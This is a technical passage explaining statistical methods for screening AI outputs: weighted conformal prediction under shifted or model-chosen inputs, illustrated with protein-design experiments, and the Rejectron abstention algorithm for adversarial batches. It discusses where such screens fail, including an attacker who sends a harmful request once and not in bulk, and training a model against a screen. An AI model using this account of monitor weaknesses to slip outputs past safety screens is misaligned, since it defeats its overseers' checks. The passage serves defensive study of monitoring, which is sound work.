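Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled data from both sources. The developer trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

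For AI outputs, the assumption most likely to fail first is that the old data include every kind of input found in the new data. If the calibration set contains no million-token prompts, no weight can make up for their absence. The weights are also hard to estimate for text. Even with the wing data, which had only five input variables, one of the classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the new data. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 0.99. Classifiers may often give such extreme probabilities for text, because prompts from different sources are easy to tell apart, as Fomin found.

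The problem is much easier if the developer knows what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if only one simple variable has shifted and everything else still depends on it in the same way, the weights depend on that variable alone. If a chatbot's users now write more often in Spanish, but the requests in each language are of the same kind as before, the developer needs only the old and new shares of each language to compute the weights.

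### Inputs that the model itself has chosen

Weighted conformal prediction requires the new inputs to be independent of the labelled data. That condition fails when a designer fits a model to the labelled data and uses it to invent new candidates. Fannjiang and colleagues extend the method to this case.

To decide whether a value y belongs in the range for a new design, the method temporarily treats y as the design's measured value. It then removes each original measurement in turn, refits the model to the other measurements and the new design, and works out which designs the refitted model would have led to. The removed measurement's weight is its probability under this hypothetical design process divided by its probability in the original data. The weights therefore account for how each measurement influenced the choice of design. With n original measurements and a simple model such as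 ridge regression, the method needs only n + 1 refits, however many values of y it checks.

The researchers tested this on fluorescent proteins. Chemists had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 possible designs, which combine 13 differences between two proteins. The researchers fitted a model to between 96 and 384 measurements and drew new designs, favouring those with high predictions. The coverage target was 90%, and the highest coverage for blue fluorescence was 92.4%, so the ranges were not much wider than they had to be. But when the researchers strongly favoured high predictions and had few measurements, many ranges included every brightness in the dataset.

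A designer can use the ranges to decide when to stop. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as the researchers favoured high predictions more strongly, but beyond a certain point the whole range exceeded the brightness of one of the original proteins less and less often.

A designer with plenty of data can avoid the refitting by keeping some data out of training and using it only for calibration. Given the fitted model, the calibration data are independent of the new designs, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction works. Fannjiang and colleagues did this with proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage was very close to 90% at every strength of selection, but at the highest strength more than 17% of the designs got an infinitely wide range.

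Both versions require the developer to know how likely the design process was to produce each candidate. Nobody knows this when an outside attacker writes the candidates. A developer who trains a language model against a screen can calculate it, but the weights can become very large. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. Getting a finite range at 90% coverage would then take roughly 180,000 calibration answers. Best-of-N selection needs fewer because the weight can't exceed N. A typical winner among 1,000 candidates has a weight of about 500, so about 4,500 calibration answers are enough.

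### Arbitrary and adversarial inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds for any test examples, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. The learner may abstain on some examples, and it sees the whole unlabeled test batch before deciding which.

The guarantee also requires a known, limited class of rules that contains the correct one. The VC dimension measures the size of this class as the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules that compare one score with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, while linear probes on 4,096 activations have a VC dimension of 4,097.

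The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the class for a rule that agrees with this classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule is left.

This works because the correct rule belongs to the class and agrees with the classifier on the training data. If the classifier were still wrong about many accepted test examples, the correct rule would disagree with it on every one it got wrong, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new examples of the same kind.

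Suppose an attacker finds one harmful request that the classifier accepts and sends it thousands of times. A screen with a fixed rule for abstaining will accept every copy. Rejectron examines the whole batch, so it can detect that classifiers consistent with the training data disagree on a large part of it, and abstain on all the copies. But if the attacker sends the request only once, the disagreement may affect too small a part of the batch for Rejectron to abstain. The guarantee limits errors only as a share of the batch, so a 2% limit would allow 200,000 errors among 10 million requests.

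The algorithm has no fixed limit on how often it abstains, because it may have to reject an entire batch of unfamiliar examples. If an attacker writes 30% of the batch, the algorithm may abstain on that 30%, but it will still accept nearly all the ordinary requests.

With n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test examples and a VC dimension of d, the error rate on test examples is at most 2ε and the rate of abstaining on ordinary examples is at most ε, where

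ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Getting ε down to 1% takes about 1.2 million labels for a single threshold and nearly 8 billion for the linear probe. These are worst-case figures, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes the error can't shrink faster than √(d/n). Halving it then takes four times as many labels.

When learned predictors screen AI outputs, the assumption that a small class of rules contains a perfect one will probably fail first. Labels from people and LLM judges contain mistakes, and a class rich enough to describe what makes an answer harmful or correct may have a huge VC dimension. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of examples, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate on test examples and its abstention rate on ordinary examples will both stay below about 3.5%.

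A laboratory choosing among proposals can realistically see the whole batch in advance, but a chatbot has to respond to each request as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an operator who can't wait could still run the algorithm once a day and inspect whatever it rejects.
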